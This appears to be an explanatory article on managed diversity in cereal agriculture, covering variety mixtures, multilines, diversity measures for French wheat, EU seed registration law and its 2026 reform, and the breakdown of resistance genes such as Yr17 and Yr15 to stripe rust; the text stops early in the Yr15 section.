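# Managed diversity in agriculture: variety mixtures, multilines and the deployment of resistance genes

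## Crop uniformity, plant disease and resistance genes

Managed diversity in agriculture is the deliberate use of several crop varieties, or several disease-resistance genes, where farmers could grow a single best variety. Most modern grain farmers instead sow a few high-yielding varieties over large areas, and the plants in any one field are nearly identical. Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer (2014) point out in *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* that this uniformity helped make mechanised farming and food processing efficient. It also means that a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) able to infect one plant can usually infect the rest, as US maize growers found in the leaf blight epidemic of 1970.

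### Why the plants of a variety are alike

A variety, or cultivar, is a named, bred form of a crop whose plants are nearly alike genetically. The 1991 treaty of UPOV, the international union that sets rules for breeders' rights, defines a variety as having characteristics that come from a particular genetic make-up, differing from every other variety in at least one of them, and staying the same when propagated. Breeders who want exclusive rights over a variety generally have to show that it is uniform as well. A standard test for wheat takes two years. According to NIAB, a British crop research organisation, examiners score details such as growth habit and ear shape, and a colour reaction on the grain can give early warning of "off-types", plants that do not match the rest.

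Wheat, barley and rice crops are uniform largely because their flowers mostly pollinate themselves. When a breeder crosses two parents, every first-generation plant carries two different versions of each gene in which the parents differed. Self-pollination halves the share of these mixed pairs in each generation, so after eight generations only 1/256, or about 0.4%, remain. The breeder picks a good plant from a late generation and multiplies its seed. The descendants are nearly identical genetically to that plant and to one another, and a hectare of wheat holds a couple of million of them.

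### How an epidemic builds within a season

Rusts, powdery mildews and rice blast are fungal diseases that spread by airborne spores and go through many generations while a single crop is standing. *Development and Validation of a Mechanistic, Weather-Based Model for Predicting Puccinia graminis* describes one generation of wheat stem rust, which begins when rain washes spores out of the air onto the plants. If the plant surface is wet and the temperature suits the fungus, a spore germinates and drives a peg into the plant within three to six hours. Pale spots appear a few days later. Masses of reddish-brown spores then break through the surface, and the plant sheds them for weeks, until it nears maturity.

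The time from infection to the first new spores, called the latent period, limits how fast an epidemic can spread. For stripe rust of wheat, known in Britain as yellow rust, the full infection cycle can take as little as 10 days in ideal conditions, according to *Yellow rust symptoms and management in wheat*, a guide from AHDB, the UK's farmer-funded development board. *Aggressiveness of Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici Isolates at High Temperatures* reports similar laboratory results, with latent periods of 9.7 to 11.3 days for fifteen samples of the fungus from Gansu, China, on susceptible seedlings at 18 °C. Rice blast is faster, with a cycle of about a week in good conditions, according to *Rice Blast*, from the University of California's pest management programme (UC IPM). A single lesion can release thousands of spores in one night and keep producing them for more than 20 days.

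*Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) uses a 120-day season in its computer model of cereal rusts. A season of that length therefore has room for about twelve generations at most, and real epidemics fit in fewer because dry or hot spells stall the fungus. But each stripe rust infection can produce 35 to about 800 new ones, depending on how much healthy wheat is within reach, according to *Dispersal Kernel Type Highly Influences Projected Relationships for Plant Disease Epidemic Severity*. Even at 35, one infection leads to about 43,000 in the third generation (35 × 35 × 35). At that rate the fungus soon runs out of healthy leaf, and by then the damage can be severe. According to AHDB, untreated fields of susceptible wheat often lose 40–50% of their yield to stripe rust, but resistant varieties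 and well-timed fungicide usually keep annual losses in Britain small.

Much of the case for growing diverse crops is that infections compound, so modest obstacles to their spread can have a large effect. If each infection produces half as many new ones, the fourth generation will be a sixteenth of the size it would have been, as long as healthy leaf is still plentiful.

The rust spores that pass from one cereal plant to the next are clones of their parent, as *Multiple genotypes within aecial clusters in Puccinia graminis and Puccinia coronata* explains. A strain that does well on a variety therefore multiplies intact, cycle after cycle. Sexual reproduction, which shuffles the fungus's genes, happens on a different host plant (barberry for wheat stem rust) and plays little or no part in many wheat regions.

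### The gene-for-gene relation

Some plants carry a gene that stops one strain of a fungus completely but has no effect on another. Harold Flor, a plant pathologist with the US Department of Agriculture, worked out why in Fargo, North Dakota, where he had moved in 1931 to study diseases of flax. He studied flax rust, a fungus that completes its sexual cycle on flax itself, so he could cross rust strains as easily as flax plants. *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants* attributes much of his success to this. Flor found that every gene that governs the host's reaction has a counterpart in the parasite that governs its ability to cause disease. *Introducing the H. H. Flor Distinguished Review in MPMI*, by Friesen, reprints Flor's one-sentence summary from 1971.

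Later work supplied the mechanism. Most of the resistance genes that biologists first isolated code for receptors inside the plant's cells, according to *Molecular mechanisms of plant NLR activation and signalling*. Each receptor recognises a particular protein that the fungus delivers into the cell, or the change that this protein causes there, and recognition sets off the plant's defences. The fungal gene for the recognised protein is an avirulence gene. With one resistance gene and two strains of the fungus there are four possible pairings:

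| | Plant without the resistance gene | Plant with the resistance gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Strain that makes the recognised protein** (avirulent) | Disease | No disease |
| **Strain that lacks the protein or makes an altered form** (virulent) | Disease | Disease |

A plant resists the disease only when it has the receptor and the fungus has the protein that the receptor recognises, which is one of four possible combinations. Losing either one lets the disease in. The fungus can lose its protein fairly easily, because mutations that break or delete a gene are much more common than mutations that create a new ability. Damann collects the early evidence in *Where Is the Specificity in Gene-for-Gene Systems?* (1987). Flor used X-rays to produce flax rust mutants that could attack a flax variety called Koto, and their virulence appeared to come from deletion of the avirulence gene. Staskawicz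 and two co-workers moved DNA from one strain of a bacterium that causes disease in soybean into three others. The recipients could no longer infect some varieties that the donor also could not infect, and they never gained the ability to infect a new one, as one would expect if the transferred genes made the bacteria recognisable. A very small change is sometimes enough. *Complex Interactions between Fungal Avirulence Genes and Their Corresponding Plant Resistance Genes* lists a fungus of oilseed rape that escapes one resistance gene through a point mutation, a change to one letter of its DNA.

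Pathologists sort such strains into races according to which resistance genes they can overcome. A race that can overcome several is called a complex race. A race is virulent on a plant if it can infect that plant despite a given resistance gene, while the severity of the disease it causes is usually called aggressiveness. To identify a race, a laboratory inoculates a standard set of varieties carrying known resistance genes and records which ones become diseased. Each extra gene doubles the number of possible races, so two genes allow four and ten genes allow 1,024. Geneticists have identified more than 30 matching pairs in flax rust alone, according to *Changing the Game*.

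The simple table leaves out the cost of virulence. The fungal protein that a resistant plant detects often helps the fungus to infect, so a race that has lost the protein may do worse on plants without the matching receptor. Rimbaud and colleagues include this in their model by replacing the four outcomes with relative infection rates. An avirulent race has a rate of 1 on the plant without the gene and 1 − ρ on the plant with it, where ρ is the strength of the resistance (ρ = 1 means immunity). A virulent race has a rate of 1 on the plant with the gene but only 1 − θ on the plant without it, where θ is the cost of virulence. If θ is zero, virulent races have no disadvantage once they have appeared. If θ is large, avirulent races outcompete them wherever farmers grow plants without the gene. In practice θ varies from gene to gene, and the long argument over whether mixtures encourage complex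 races depends partly on how large it is.

Not every crop disease fits Flor's gene-for-gene scheme. In Victoria blight of oats, the fungus makes a toxin that harms only plants with a particular sensitivity gene. Damann compares the table for this disease with Flor's and shows that the pattern is reversed, with only one of the four pairings of plant and fungus producing disease.

### Major genes and partial resistance

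Major gene resistance is strong resistance from one gene, effective against some races of a pathogen but not others. Partial resistance slows a disease without stopping it, and usually depends on many genes, each with a small effect. Older books call the first vertical resistance and the second horizontal resistance. The two types are not fully distinct, since some single genes give incomplete protection.

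Partial resistance can act at several points in the fungal life cycle. Fewer of the spores that land may infect the plant, the latent period may be longer, and each lesion may produce fewer spores or stop producing them sooner. Any of these effects makes a difference over a season. For example, lengthening the latent period from 10 days to 15 reduces the number of generations that fit in a 120-day season from twelve to eight.

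The two kinds of resistance also fail differently. A major gene tends to fail all at once, because a race either triggers the receptor or does not. Partial resistance erodes gradually; in the model of Rimbaud and colleagues, the fungus needs five separate steps to overcome one partial-resistance trait completely. Many pathologists expect partial resistance to last longer for this reason, and because it puts less pressure on the fungus to change. Mikaberidze and colleagues also expect this, but note that pathogens do adapt to partial resistance, though more slowly, and that it has been used less than major genes. Major genes are attractive because a breeder can follow a single gene through a crossing programme, and the crop stays free of the disease until a virulent race appears.

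### One season and many

An epidemic and the evolution of a pathogen happen on different timescales. Within a season, the number of infections that build up before harvest matters to the farmer. Over years, the pathogen population also changes, as races that can infect the popular varieties replace those that cannot.

Crop uniformity helps pathogens overcome resistance genes because pathogens produce so many spores. If one spore in ten million carries the mutation needed to overcome a resistance gene, three thousand lesions shedding three thousand spores each, about nine million in total, would produce roughly one such mutant. A badly diseased field has far more lesions than that. Nearly all the mutants die, since most spores never land on a suitable leaf. But if the surrounding fields all carry the same resistance gene, a mutant that does land on one can spread through the entire crop without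 competition from the older races.

Harvest then sharply reduces the pathogen population. Rimbaud and colleagues assume that one infection in ten thousand survives the gap between crops. Stripe rust needs living green plants to survive the winter, and these are often stray wheat from the previous harvest or crops sown in autumn. Stem rust generally does not survive the winter in temperate regions, and new epidemics there start from spores blown in from warmer ones. A farmer's risk therefore depends partly on what others have planted, sometimes far away.

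A method of deploying resistance genes can do well on one timescale and badly on another. In *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018) simulated 48 seasons and found that disease control and durable resistance did not necessarily go together, and that no way of deploying two major genes was best under all conditions.

### Where diversity can be kept

Diversity can sit inside a single plant, among the plants of a field, between fields, between years, or in storage.

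Breeders can combine several resistance genes in one variety, called a pyramid, so that a race of the pathogen has to overcome all of them to cause disease. Farmers can also combine different plants within a field, using a variety mixture or a multiline. A variety mixture is two or more existing varieties grown together, as mixed seed or in alternating rows, so it can use whatever seed is already on the market. A multiline is a mixture of lines bred to be alike in everything but their disease-resistance genes. It gives a more even crop, which suits machinery and processors, but it takes many years of repeated crossing to make, and Mikaberidze and colleagues warn that the result is unlikely to have the best yield or quality everywhere.

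On a larger scale, a mosaic is a landscape in which different fields carry different varieties. A rotation here is a planned succession of varieties with different resistance genes in the same field, although farmers more often use the word for a succession of different crops. Storage means gene banks, which are collections of seed or plant tissue for breeding and research. Gene banks do not protect the current crop, but breeders can search them for new resistance genes when the old ones fail.

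Some of these methods are easier to test than others. A researcher can compare a mixture with its component varieties in small plots within a single season, whereas a fair trial of a mosaic needs a whole landscape and several years. In 2018 Rimbaud and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had compared several of the main methods, and it dealt with root-knot nematodes on peppers, not with a fungus on a cereal. The evidence for most of the methods therefore has to come from separate trials, models and records of what happened when farmers adopted them. It needs to show how much each method reduces epidemic risk, and how much it adds to farmers' work and lowers the yield and selling price of the crop.

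## How uniform planted crops are, and why growers, processors and regulators prefer uniformity

How much a country could gain from mixing varieties depends on how uniform its crops already are, and the number of varieties is a poor measure of uniformity. France's official catalogue lists 437 winter bread wheats, according to the French Academy of Agriculture, but a few may cover most of the land, and varieties with different names may carry the same resistance gene. Older counts are even less reliable, because sellers sometimes used several names for one wheat, or one name for several. When France set up its wheat catalogue in 1933, comparing the plants cut the list from 562 varieties to 170.

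### Measuring planted diversity

Better measures start from pᵢ, the share of the crop's area that variety i covers. The simplest is the share of the leading variety, or of the leading five together. Simpson's index takes in all the shares:

Simpson's index = Σpᵢ²

This is the probability that two hectares picked at random carry the same variety. Researchers often report 1 − Σpᵢ² instead, so that a higher figure means more diversity, or 1/Σpᵢ², which is the effective number of varieties. An effective number of four means that the crop is as diverse, by this index, as one in which four varieties each cover a quarter of the land. Shannon's index gives more weight to the rarer varieties:

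H′ = −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ

Its effective number is e raised to the power H′.

Suppose ten varieties each cover 10% of a region's wheat land. The effective number of varieties is 1/(10 × 0.1²) = 10. Now suppose six of the ten share one resistance gene, while the other four each carry a different one. Grouping the varieties by gene gives five types, and the effective number of types is 1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5.

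| | Grouped by variety | Grouped by resistance gene |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 5 |
| Share of the leading type | 10% | 60% |
| Simpson's index (Σpᵢ²) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Effective number (Simpson) | 10 | 2.5 |
| Shannon's index (H′) | 2.30 | 1.23 |
| Effective number (Shannon) | 10 | 3.4 |

A fungal race that overcomes the shared gene can attack 60% of this land, although no variety covers more than a tenth of it.

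Researchers can rarely group real fields this way, because they need to know both what farmers sowed and which genes each variety carries. *Diversification, loss, and virulence gains of the major effector AvrStb6* (Sampaio, Tralamazza and colleagues, 2025) does so in France for one gene, Stb6, which protects wheat against some strains of the fungus that causes septoria leaf blotch. The researchers tested 1,327 wheat varieties for Stb6 and matched the results to yearly area records from the DiverCILand database, which covered roughly 80–100% of French wheat. The share of wheat carrying Stb6 rose from 23% in 1999 to 52% in 2007. With 52% of the land in a single group, the effective number by gene cannot exceed 1/0.52², or about 3.7, however many varieties farmers sow. Yr15, a gene against stripe rust that many varieties share, creates the same kind of exposure. The share of wheat carrying Stb6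 measures how widely farmers relied on the gene, but is a poor guide to how well it protected them. Sampaio and colleagues predicted from the fungus's DNA that most European strains could already attack plants with Stb6.

Area shares also treat any two varieties as completely different, even if they are sisters. The coefficient of parentage, f, corrects for this by using breeding records. It is the probability that two varieties carry the same copy of a gene, inherited from a common ancestor. For fully inbred lines, f is 1 between a variety and itself, 0 between unrelated varieties, and 0.5 between two lines from one cross of unrelated parents. The expected difference between two random hectares is then

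Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ (1 − fᵢⱼ)

Ten unrelated varieties with equal areas score 0.9, the same as under 1 − Σpᵢ², while ten sister lines from one cross score only 0.45. The formula is a case of Rao's quadratic entropy, which accepts any measure of the distance between two varieties. *Application of a partitioning procedure based on Rao quadratic entropy index* uses Rao's index to separate the components of diversity in French wheat from 1981 to 2006. One weakness of pedigree figures is that they assume each parent passed on half of its genes, even though breeders select among the offspring.

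Measuring diversity with DNA markers avoids that assumption. At each marker, Nei's gene diversity is 1 − Σq², where q is the frequency of each form of the marker among the varieties. Researchers then average the result over many markers. *L'évolution de la filière blé tendre en France entre 1980 et 2006* (Perronne, Hannachi and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two pure lines and two genes. If the lines differ at both genes and share the land equally, the area index (1 − Σpᵢ²) and the gene diversity are both 0.5. If they differ at only one gene, the gene diversity drops to 0.25 but the area index stays at 0.5. If they differ at both genes but one line covers three quarters of the land, the area-weighted gene diversity is 0.375.

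Measures of crop diversity can move in different directions. According to slides from the Académie d'agriculture that compare French bread wheats between 1950 and 1980 by pedigree, appearance and proteins, the results need not correlate. Such measures can also miss a shared vulnerability to disease, because two varieties can differ at most markers and still share the one resistance gene that a new pathogen race overcomes.

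### Whether diversity has fallen

A meta-analysis of 44 publications, mostly on cereals in Europe and North America, found no steady decline in the genetic diversity of varieties released during the twentieth century. It made 732 comparisons of marker diversity between decades, 421 of them for wheat. Diversity was about 6% lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, and then recovered. The decades with the highest and lowest diversity differed by less than 9%. Small studies produced most of the large swings, which helps to explain why individual papers on the same crop so often conflict.

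But that analysis covered the varieties breeders released, and farmers may all choose the same few. In Australia, for example, more than 80% of sorghum growers adopted new hybrids resistant to midge, an insect pest, and the crop's genetic diversity narrowed. The analysis also left out landraces, the locally adapted and genetically varied populations that farmers grew before modern breeding.

French researchers tried to fill both gaps for bread wheat. FRB (2011), the French foundation for biodiversity research, published a summary of their work, which combined records of what farmers sowed from 1912 to 2006 with the DNA of 1,104 varieties at 35 markers. The number of varieties rose over the whole period, despite a drop between the late 1950s and early 1970s. Nei's index did not rise, so the varieties of 2006 were about as closely related as those of 1912. A third measure, Ht\*, which also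 accounts for area shares and the variation within each variety, fell sharply. Most of the fall came before 1964, as pure lines replaced landraces and the less uniform lines of early breeders. *Explaining the decrease in the genetic diversity of wheat in France* (Bonnin, Bonneuil and colleagues, 2014) used the same measure and found a later cause as well. Towards the end of the century, different French departments increasingly grew the same varieties, and those varieties became more alike.

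The group had introduced Ht\* in Bonneuil and colleagues' *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity* (2012) to show that a longer list of varieties can go with less diversity. A published critique with the same title plus a question mark argues that the calculation greatly overstates the diversity of the landrace era. Landraces in collections have lost most of their internal diversity, so the group estimated how much each had once contained and added it to the differences measured between the surviving samples. According to the critique, this counts much of the variation twice.

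If every landrace once held two forms of a gene in equal numbers, the true diversity was 0.5, all of it within the landraces. When a collection keeps one plant line from each landrace, about half its lines carry each form, so the diversity between lines is already close to 0.5. Adding back another 0.5 for the variation within each landrace gives about twice the true figure.

If the critique is right, the simpler Nei index comes close to the total diversity of the landrace era, and the total may have changed little. But the distribution of that diversity has clearly changed, because a landrace field held many types of plant side by side and a pure-line field holds only one. A spore that drifts a metre in a modern field therefore lands on a plant like the one it left, even if the next farm grows something different.

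The data since 1980 avoid the landrace problem, because pure lines covered almost 99% of French wheat land. Perronne and colleagues used yearly surveys of about 500 farmers and the DNA of 710 varieties. In northern departments, farmers grew more varieties over time and spread them more evenly over the land, yet genetic diversity fell. In the south-west, the number of varieties was steadier, and genetic diversity fluctuated as a few varieties came to dominate. A fuller account of this work, *Temporal evolution of varietal, spatial and genetic diversity of bread wheat*, describes the northern decline as slight but continuous and reports that the number of varieties did not help explain changes in Ht\*.

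The evidence is less ambiguous for durum, the wheat used for pasta. In slides from INRAE, the French agricultural research institute, Nei's index is 0.56 for French landraces, 0.50 for varieties from 1966–1980 and 0.40 for those after 1990. The index fell by more than a quarter overall, although these figures are based on only 14 markers.

The largest review of the subject covered hundreds of sources from the past 80 years, according to New Phytologist's *Crop diversity needed today for tomorrow's food security and nutrition*. Almost 80% of the studies found evidence that diversity had declined. That figure does not measure how large the losses were, because a study of a crop that lost its landraces counts the same as a study of one whose modern varieties became slightly more related. The review and the meta-analysis can both be right if most of the loss came when farmers gave up landraces.

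### Harvesting, and growing the best variety

A combine harvester normally crosses a field once. If some plants are still green, their damp grain raises the moisture of the whole load and the farmer has to pay for drying. If others ripened much earlier, their grain may have fallen or begun to sprout in the ear. Farmers also time fertiliser, fungicide and growth regulators by the crop's stage of development, which is easier when all the plants reach each stage together. These problems limit which varieties a farmer can sensibly mix, but those of similar height and ripening date can still be grown together.

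Growers can lose yield by mixing the best variety with others. Suppose the leading wheat yields 9.0 tonnes per hectare and the runner-up 8.6. If each performs in a mixture as it does alone, an equal mixture yields 8.8 tonnes. To match the leader, the mixture must gain another 0.2 tonnes, a little over 2%, from lower disease or some other benefit. Mixtures do have the advantage that farmers need not pick a single variety without knowing for certain which will yield most next year. But variety trials give a fair indication, and farmers can also use fungicide if the variety they choose suffers from disease.

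Fertiliser and pesticides also let one variety suit a large area, because they can even out many of the differences between conventional farms. Anders Borgen, a Danish organic plant breeder, makes this point in Østergård and Fontaine (2006), *Proceedings of the COST SUSVAR workshop on Cereal crop diversity*. Organic farms differ widely in soil fertility and in which diseases affect their crops, so they need different varieties. Borgen adds that organic farmers nevertheless mostly grow the same varieties as other farmers.

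A farmer also has little reason to try to reduce the regional risk. One farm that switches to a less common variety hardly changes the number of spores in the air, and the farmer bears any loss of yield alone while neighbours share any benefit.

### What millers and maltsters buy

Flour mills need wheat that behaves the same way in every delivery. Grain hardness affects how the wheat breaks apart under the rollers, and the amount and strength of its gluten affect how the dough rises. FRB lists the industrialisation and concentration of French milling, along with new farming practices, among the reasons breeders from the 1880s onwards turned to more uniform wheats that stayed upright.

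One bread-making class of wheat, BPS, accounts for 60–70% of the French market, according to *Evolution des caractéristiques des variétés de blé tendre cultivées en France* (du Cheyron, 2021). Several varieties can meet the standard for a class, so in principle a farmer could mix them and still deliver grain of the right quality. Mills routinely blend wheats to get a consistent flour, but they prefer to do so after testing each lot, because they can then set the proportions. In a field mixture, the proportions depend partly on which variety did best that season.

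Maltsters have a stronger technical objection. They soak barley, let it sprout for several days and then dry it. As the barley sprouts, its enzymes break down the grain's cell walls and make its starch accessible to the brewer. Varieties differ in how quickly they take up water and sprout. In a mixed batch, some grains may still be hard when others have broken down too much, and brewers get less extract from the malt or have trouble filtering the liquid. Maltsters therefore usually contract for one named variety and may reject a load that contains others.

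Some processors have nonetheless used mixed grain. Østergård and Fontaine's workshop on cereal diversity, held in France in 2006, opened with talks on the subject because people in the field often thought diversity was good for growers but bad for buyers of high-quality grain. The talks included examples of mixtures used for baking and distilling. East German maltsters also took mixed barley in the 1980s, under a state programme that selected the components with malting in mind. These cases show that the technical obstacles can be overcome by choosing compatible varieties. They are weaker evidence about ordinary buyers, because the workshop dealt mainly with organic and low-input farming, and East German maltsters had less choice of suppliers than Western companies.

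Variety mixtures are easier to sell as feed, because livestock farmers buy grain mainly for its energy and protein and have little reason to care how many varieties it contains. But a grower who mixes varieties may lose the premium for bread or malting grain, and that loss can outweigh a modest gain in yield.

### How breeders and seed companies earn money

A breeder pays for years of crossing and trials before selling any seed, and earns the money back through royalties. Borgen explains that a variety suited to a large area therefore brings a better return than one for a local niche. Organic cereal breeding depends mostly on public and private support, because seed sales in each of its many small markets are too low to pay for a breeding programme.

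French wheat growers also pay breeders when they sow seed saved from their own harvest. Under a 2001 agreement, they pay a levy on each tonne of grain they deliver, though small producers are exempt. Perronne and colleagues report that breeders receive 85% of the net proceeds, in proportion to the seed they sell, and that the rest goes to a research fund. The largest payments therefore again go to the companies with the most popular varieties.

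Plant breeders' rights also affect diversity by letting any breeder use a competitor's protected variety as a parent without permission. Perronne and colleagues credit this exemption with spreading genetic progress and encouraging incremental improvements. It also means that a good new wheat can soon appear in the pedigrees of competing varieties. Borgen gives the example of barley, where breeders put a single gene for resistance to powdery mildew, mlo, into most varieties within about a decade. Each company had a good reason to use the gene and did not have to consider how much of the country's barley would come to depend on it.

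Mixtures make extra work for seed merchants, who have to produce and clean each component separately, then blend them and sell the result under a name that farmers do not yet know. Breeders' rights cover the components, but a mixture is not a variety and cannot earn its own royalty. When farmers save mixed seed, its proportions also shift from year to year.

In France, the same cooperatives and merchants often multiply seed, advise farmers, supply their chemicals and buy their grain. Perronne and colleagues cite research that describes the result as technological lock-in, in which each participant's equipment and habits fit those of the others, so none can easily change alone. For example, a farmer may want to sow a mixture, but the local grain store may have no separate bin for it and no reason to set one aside until enough farmers deliver mixed grain.

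### Registration and recommended lists

European law has long required a new variety of a major crop to pass two sets of tests before anyone can sell its seed. The first covers distinctness, uniformity and stability (DUS), which breeders must also show to obtain exclusive rights. The second, for farm crops such as cereals, covers value for cultivation and use (VCU). In France, du Cheyron explains, a new wheat must offer some improvement on current varieties, and examiners consider its yield, its quality and traits that keep yield steady, such as disease resistance.

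These rules began partly as consumer protection. Farmers cannot tell varieties apart by looking at the seed, and an unchecked market could become confusing, as the 562 French wheat names of 1933 show. A uniform variety is easy to describe, so inspectors can check whether the seed matches its label. Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, still defends the system on the grounds of identity and quality.

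The rules also shut out landraces. FRB describes how France set up a technical committee on plant breeding in 1942 and then required official authorisation for new varieties, with tests that gradually became stricter. By 1964 modern pure lines were the only bread wheats that farmers grew and sellers could legally market. Registration was not the only cause, since landraces had already disappeared from the Paris basin and much of the north early in the century because breeders' lines suited intensive farming there. In the south-west and on the edges of the main grain regions, landraces still covered 85% of bread wheat land in 1912 and were not fully replaced until the early 1960s.

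The distinctness test adds less diversity than its name suggests, because a new wheat can pass on a difference in ear shape or leaf colour and still carry the same resistance genes as its competitors. The value test compares varieties individually with the current leaders. A variety can gain credit for resisting disease, but not for resisting it in a different way from the varieties farmers already grow.

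Recommended lists narrow the choice further. In Britain, AHDB runs further trials of the more promising registered cereals and publishes their yields, disease ratings and grain quality in a yearly list. Millers and maltsters contribute assessments of which varieties they are willing to buy. Such lists save each farmer much testing and steer many away from disease-prone varieties. They also give thousands of farmers the same ranking, based on plots in which each variety grows alone. A variety that is mediocre by itself but valuable in a mixture would not rank well.

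### The law on mixtures and heterogeneous seed

These rules restrict the sale of mixed seed, but they don't stop farmers from buying two registered varieties and sowing them together. The EU's 1966 cereal seed directive allows the sale of specified mixtures of varieties if scientific or technical knowledge suggests that they will be particularly effective against the spread of a pest or disease. Each variety must meet the normal marketing rules before mixing, so a seed company can sell a mixture of modern varieties but cannot include an unregistered landrace.

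Populations bred to be diverse needed a different legal route because they cannot pass a uniformity test. Breeders can create them by crossing many parents, sowing the offspring together and letting the population change over the years in the place where farmers will use it. Between 2014 and 2021, the EU allowed the sale of such populations of wheat, barley, oats and maize as an experiment. Regulation 2018/848, the EU's law on organic production, then created a permanent category called organic heterogeneous material, which has applied since January 2022.

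The regulation defines this material as a group of plants of one species that share some visible characteristics but differ widely in genetics and appearance. Only the whole population, not a small sample of plants, can represent the material. The supplier must produce it organically and send the authorities a description that includes the parents and the breeding method. If the authorities raise no objection within three months, sales can begin without the DUS and VCU tests. The definition explicitly excludes mixtures of varieties, which stay under the ordinary seed rules.

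### The EU reform in late 2026

The EU is close to replacing its seed laws. The European Commission proposed a single regulation in July 2023, which would repeal ten existing directives, according to the text in the Council of the EU's *Regulation on plant reproductive material* (2026). The Council's progress note for ministers, *Regulation on the production and marketing of plant reproductive material* (2026), reports that negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal on 15 June 2026. The deal keeps the value test compulsory for potatoes, vines and farm crops other than turf grasses, but renames it "value for sustainable cultivation and use". It sets lighter rules for conservation varieties, locally adapted varieties and seed for organic farming.

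Euroseeds (2026) called the result a conservative reform that preserves registration and performance testing while giving niche markets some relief. On the other side of the debate, ARCHE NOAH, an Austrian association that conserves and distributes old crop varieties, expects a larger change. In APA-OTS's *Brüssel* (2026), a press release of 7 December, it welcomed equal market access for diverse varieties and an end to limits on their quantity and region of origin. It also claimed credit for keeping cereals within the new freedom, which others had wanted to restrict to fruit and vegetables. It complained that farmers may not sell their own seed and may exchange it only within limits on quantity and distance.

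According to the same release, the member states were approving the law in Brussels that day, with Austria abstaining. ARCHE NOAH expects the Parliament to vote in January 2027 and the new rules to apply from early 2031, once the EU has settled dozens of detailed provisions. The present directives remain in force until then. Easier registration would widen the range of seed on sale, but growers who sow a diverse wheat will still need a mill willing to buy it.

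## How widely grown resistance genes fail, and what makes resistance last

When farmers grow the same few varieties, they often rely on the same resistance gene, and plant pathologists call the usual result a boom-and-bust cycle. It starts when a breeder crosses a new major gene into a good variety, which then stays healthy while others are diseased. Farmers sow more of it and rival breeders use it as a parent, so the gene spreads over more land each year. Eventually a spore with a mutation that overcomes the resistance lands on one of these plants. Its descendants can infect a vast area of crop that other races cannot, and the gene may fail within a few seasons, or even one. Farmers then spray more fungicide or change variety, and breeders introduce another gene, which may fail too.

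### Why the planted area matters

The area planted with a gene affects both the chance that a virulent race gets started and the speed at which it then spreads. Until such a race exists, the fungus can reproduce only on plants without the gene, so virulent mutants arise there. The mutation gives them no advantage until they reach a plant that carries the gene. If spores scatter evenly, each mutant is ten times as likely to reach one when the gene covers 50% of the land as when it covers 5%. But the fungus then has less land on which to produce mutants (50% instead of 95%), so the overall chance that a virulent race gets started is about five times as high.

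A short calculation gives the speed. Let p be the gene's share of the land and θ, as before, the cost of virulence on plants without the gene. If the gene gives complete resistance, avirulent spores can infect only the remaining 1 − p of the land. In each generation the virulent race then grows, relative to the avirulent one, by a factor of

w = 1 − θ + p/(1 − p)

With a cost of 10% (θ = 0.1), the results are:

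| Share of land with the gene | Growth factor per generation (w) | Change after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | falls to 0.6 times its starting ratio |
| 20% | 1.15 | rises 4-fold |
| 50% | 1.90 | rises about 600-fold |

The break-even point is reached when the resistance gene is grown on about 9% of the land. Below that, the virulent race declines even though it can infect every plant, which may be why some genes last for years in minor varieties and fail soon after they become popular. But if virulence carries no fitness penalty, the virulent race becomes more common however little of the land is planted with the gene. Real spores also tend to land near where they started, so a cluster of fields with the same gene can support a virulent race even if the gene is rare nationally.

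### Rothwell Perdix, Yr17 and the UK survey

The British wheat Rothwell Perdix had the top rating of 9 for resistance to stripe rust (called yellow rust in Britain) at the start of 1966, but it was dropped from the recommended list for 1967 because a new race of the rust could attack it. According to AHDB's *50 years of the UK Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey* (2017), this surprised many people, and the meetings that followed led to a national survey of cereal diseases in 1967.

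Niab runs the survey today, and anyone can post diseased leaves to it. Hubbard and Nellist (2023) explain in *United Kingdom Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey 2023 Annual Report* that staff multiply and store the fungus from each sample. After July they choose at least 25 samples per disease for race testing, and they declare a new race when a sample is virulent against a gene, combination of genes or variety that no earlier UK sample had overcome.

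Early detection did not always change the advice farmers received. One of the first new stripe rust races the survey found became common in its samples between 1969 and 1971, but the wheat variety Joss Cambier kept its 1968 rating of 6 until 1972, when it dropped to 3.

In the 1990s farmers kept planting wheat with the resistance gene Yr17 after surveys had found yellow rust that could overcome it. Breeders had moved Yr17 into wheat from a wild grass, mainly because the same piece of DNA gave resistance to eyespot, a disease of the stem base. The first varieties with the gene appeared in France in the 1970s, and one of them, Pernel, covered 5–7% of French wheat land in the late 1980s without any report of virulent rust. Bayles, Flath and colleagues (2000) report in *Breakdown of the Yr17 resistance to yellow rust of wheat* that Yr17 varieties covered about 1% of the wheat area in Britain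 and Denmark in 1993. Surveys found the first virulent samples in both countries in 1994, but the area kept growing, to about 55% in Denmark in 1996 and 35% in Britain in 1997. By 1997 nearly all the rust samples from both countries were virulent. Bayles and colleagues suggest that effective, affordable fungicides made such warnings easier to ignore.

Virulence also became common where farmers grew little Yr17 wheat. Germany had almost none and France had less than 5% until 1998, yet more than 70% of samples from each country were virulent by 1999. Spores had probably blown in from Britain or Denmark. The most common race could also overcome seven other known resistances, so it could live on many varieties without Yr17. A country's own use of a gene is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and p in the calculation above has to cover the whole region the spores travel across.

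### The failure of Yr15 in 2025

The gene Yr15 came from wild emmer, a relative of wheat, in the 1980s, and breeders have used it widely since the late 1990s. *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* (Davis, Chia and colleagues) reports that it gave seedlings and adult plants almost complete protection against stripe (yellow) rust for over three decades. Virulence turned up occasionally. According to *Yr15-virulence in Yellow Rust Confirmed in Continental Europe* (2025), the Global Rust Reference Center at Aarhus University in Denmark had tested thousands of samples from more than 50 countries and found one virulent case, from 2002. That strain never became a problem.

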